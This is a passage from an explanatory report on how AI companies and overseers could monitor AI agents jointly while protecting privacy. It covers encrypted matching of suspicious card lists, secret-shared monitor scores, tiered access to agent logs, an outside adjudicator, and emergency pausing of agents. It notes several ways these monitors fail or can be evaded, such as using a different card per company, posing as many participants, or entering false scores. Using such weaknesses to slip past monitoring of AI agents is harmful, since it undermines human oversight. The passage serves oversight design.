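Exchanging ordinary hashes of the card numbers would not be safe, because a computer could hash every possible number and look for matches. In one common method, each company instead locks the entries with a secret number of its own. It first converts a card number into another number, $h$, in a way both companies know. The first company raises $h$ to its secret power $a$, the second uses its secret power $b$, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number $p$. They then exchange the results and apply their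 own powers to what they receive. The order makes no difference:

$$(h^a)^b \equiv (h^b)^a \pmod p$$

With $h = 2$, $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $p = 23$, the first company sends 8 and the second turns it into 16. The second company sends 9, and the first turns that into 16 too, so they know they have the same card. In practice the numbers are so large that neither company can work backwards to the other's cards.

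If two companies compared lists of 5,000 and 8,000 suspicious cards and 40 were on both, they could learn which 40 matched and only the number of the others. But the comparison finds only exact matches, so it would miss an attacker who used a different card at each company. A company could also cheat by adding cards it had no reason to suspect, such as those of a rival's customers or a group of journalists, to find out which of them were on the other list. An independent auditor could check a sample of entries before each comparison.

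A match also doesn't show what the person did. To combine weak evidence, each company could run the same monitor on its own data and contribute only a score. Suppose three companies score the same cardholder 4, 3 and 5, and a total above 10 justifies an investigation. Each pair of companies agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its score and the other subtracts from its own.

| Company | Own score | Random numbers added or subtracted | What it sends |
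|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +17, −8 | 13 |
| B | 3 | −17, +21 | 7 |
| C | 5 | +8, −21 | −8 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the party that adds up the results learns the total, 12, but not what any company contributed. No company had enough evidence alone, and none had to show its customers' conversations to the others. This would catch some distributed harm that a shared blocklist misses.

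Adding up the three companies' separate scores would still catch less than a monitor that read everything together. A score of 4 might mean that someone had asked about network security, and three such scores could belong to a student with three subscriptions. The monitor in Brown and colleagues' test could compare the requests themselves and look for signs of a common plan. With separate scores, somebody would have to open the records to do that. The secrecy is also weak, since any two of the companies could subtract their own scores from the total and learn the third's. A company that entered a false score would be hard to catch because nobody else can see the score.

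These methods need a known set of participants who follow the same procedure, as in a marketplace with agreed rules. On the open internet, a newcomer could pose as twenty companies and outnumber the honest ones. Open environments have no central governing authority, as Reid and colleagues point out, so nobody could keep the newcomer out or make everyone use the same monitor. These methods are therefore more realistic for a few large AI companies than for the agents that people run at home.

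### Levels of access and outside approval

Cryptography can enforce an access rule, but somebody has to decide what the rule should be. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail a party sees and how many records it can reach. Their levels of detail are totals, individual records without identities, and records that identify people. A party might have access to every record, to those that match an approved search, or only to particular records that it gives a compelling reason to see. The table gives an example use for each combination.

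| | Every record | Records matching an approved search | Particular records on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Research on how people use agents | Counting agents that sold one share in the same hour | Measuring one company's error rate |
| Records without identities | Comparing all sellers' prices | Looking for a known pattern of fraud | Reconstructing an accident |
| Records with identities | Universal surveillance | Checking traders above a certain size | Investigating one suspect |

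Chan and colleagues think each party should have the least access it needs for a legitimate purpose. An overseer could begin with little detail and apply for more as the evidence grew. In Krook's imagined plot, the overseer might run an approved search for agents that had ordered fertiliser, rented storage or bought tickets to a sporting event, with code numbers in place of users' names. If the same code appeared for all three actions, the overseer could ask an outside adjudicator for permission to identify that user, while most people whose agents had bought fertiliser would stay anonymous.

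The search would have to cover many innocent people's records, and it would fail if the plotter had a different code for each task. Removing names can also do very little to protect privacy. The NSA's phone records contained no names, but a phone number is easy to connect to a person, and so is an agent's log that mentions its user's employer, street and illness.

An adjudicator is useful only if it sometimes refuses requests. From 1979 to 2012, the US surveillance court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. That count understates the court's scrutiny, because the government also withdrew or changed applications that the judges questioned. Over three months in 2013, the court found that about a quarter of applications had changed substantially. The greater weakness was that the judges usually heard only the government's side and relied on its account of how its systems worked, as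 they did with the alert list. The 2015 law that left phone records with the companies also let the court appoint outside experts to argue for privacy. An adjudicator for AI agents would need such experts from the start, along with its own access to the log of searches.

Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use their data. A trust could appoint one of the custodians, giving the people in the records a say in whether to open them. If many of the trust's members belonged to the group under investigation, it would be a poor judge of requests about them, which is a reason to give it one share of the key rather than a veto.

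Getting the adjudicator's approval takes time, and an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. The overseer could be allowed to pause a dangerous agent immediately, provided that it applied for approval within a day and released the agent if the adjudicator refused. Pausing an agent doesn't require reading its logs, so the logs could stay locked even in an emergency.
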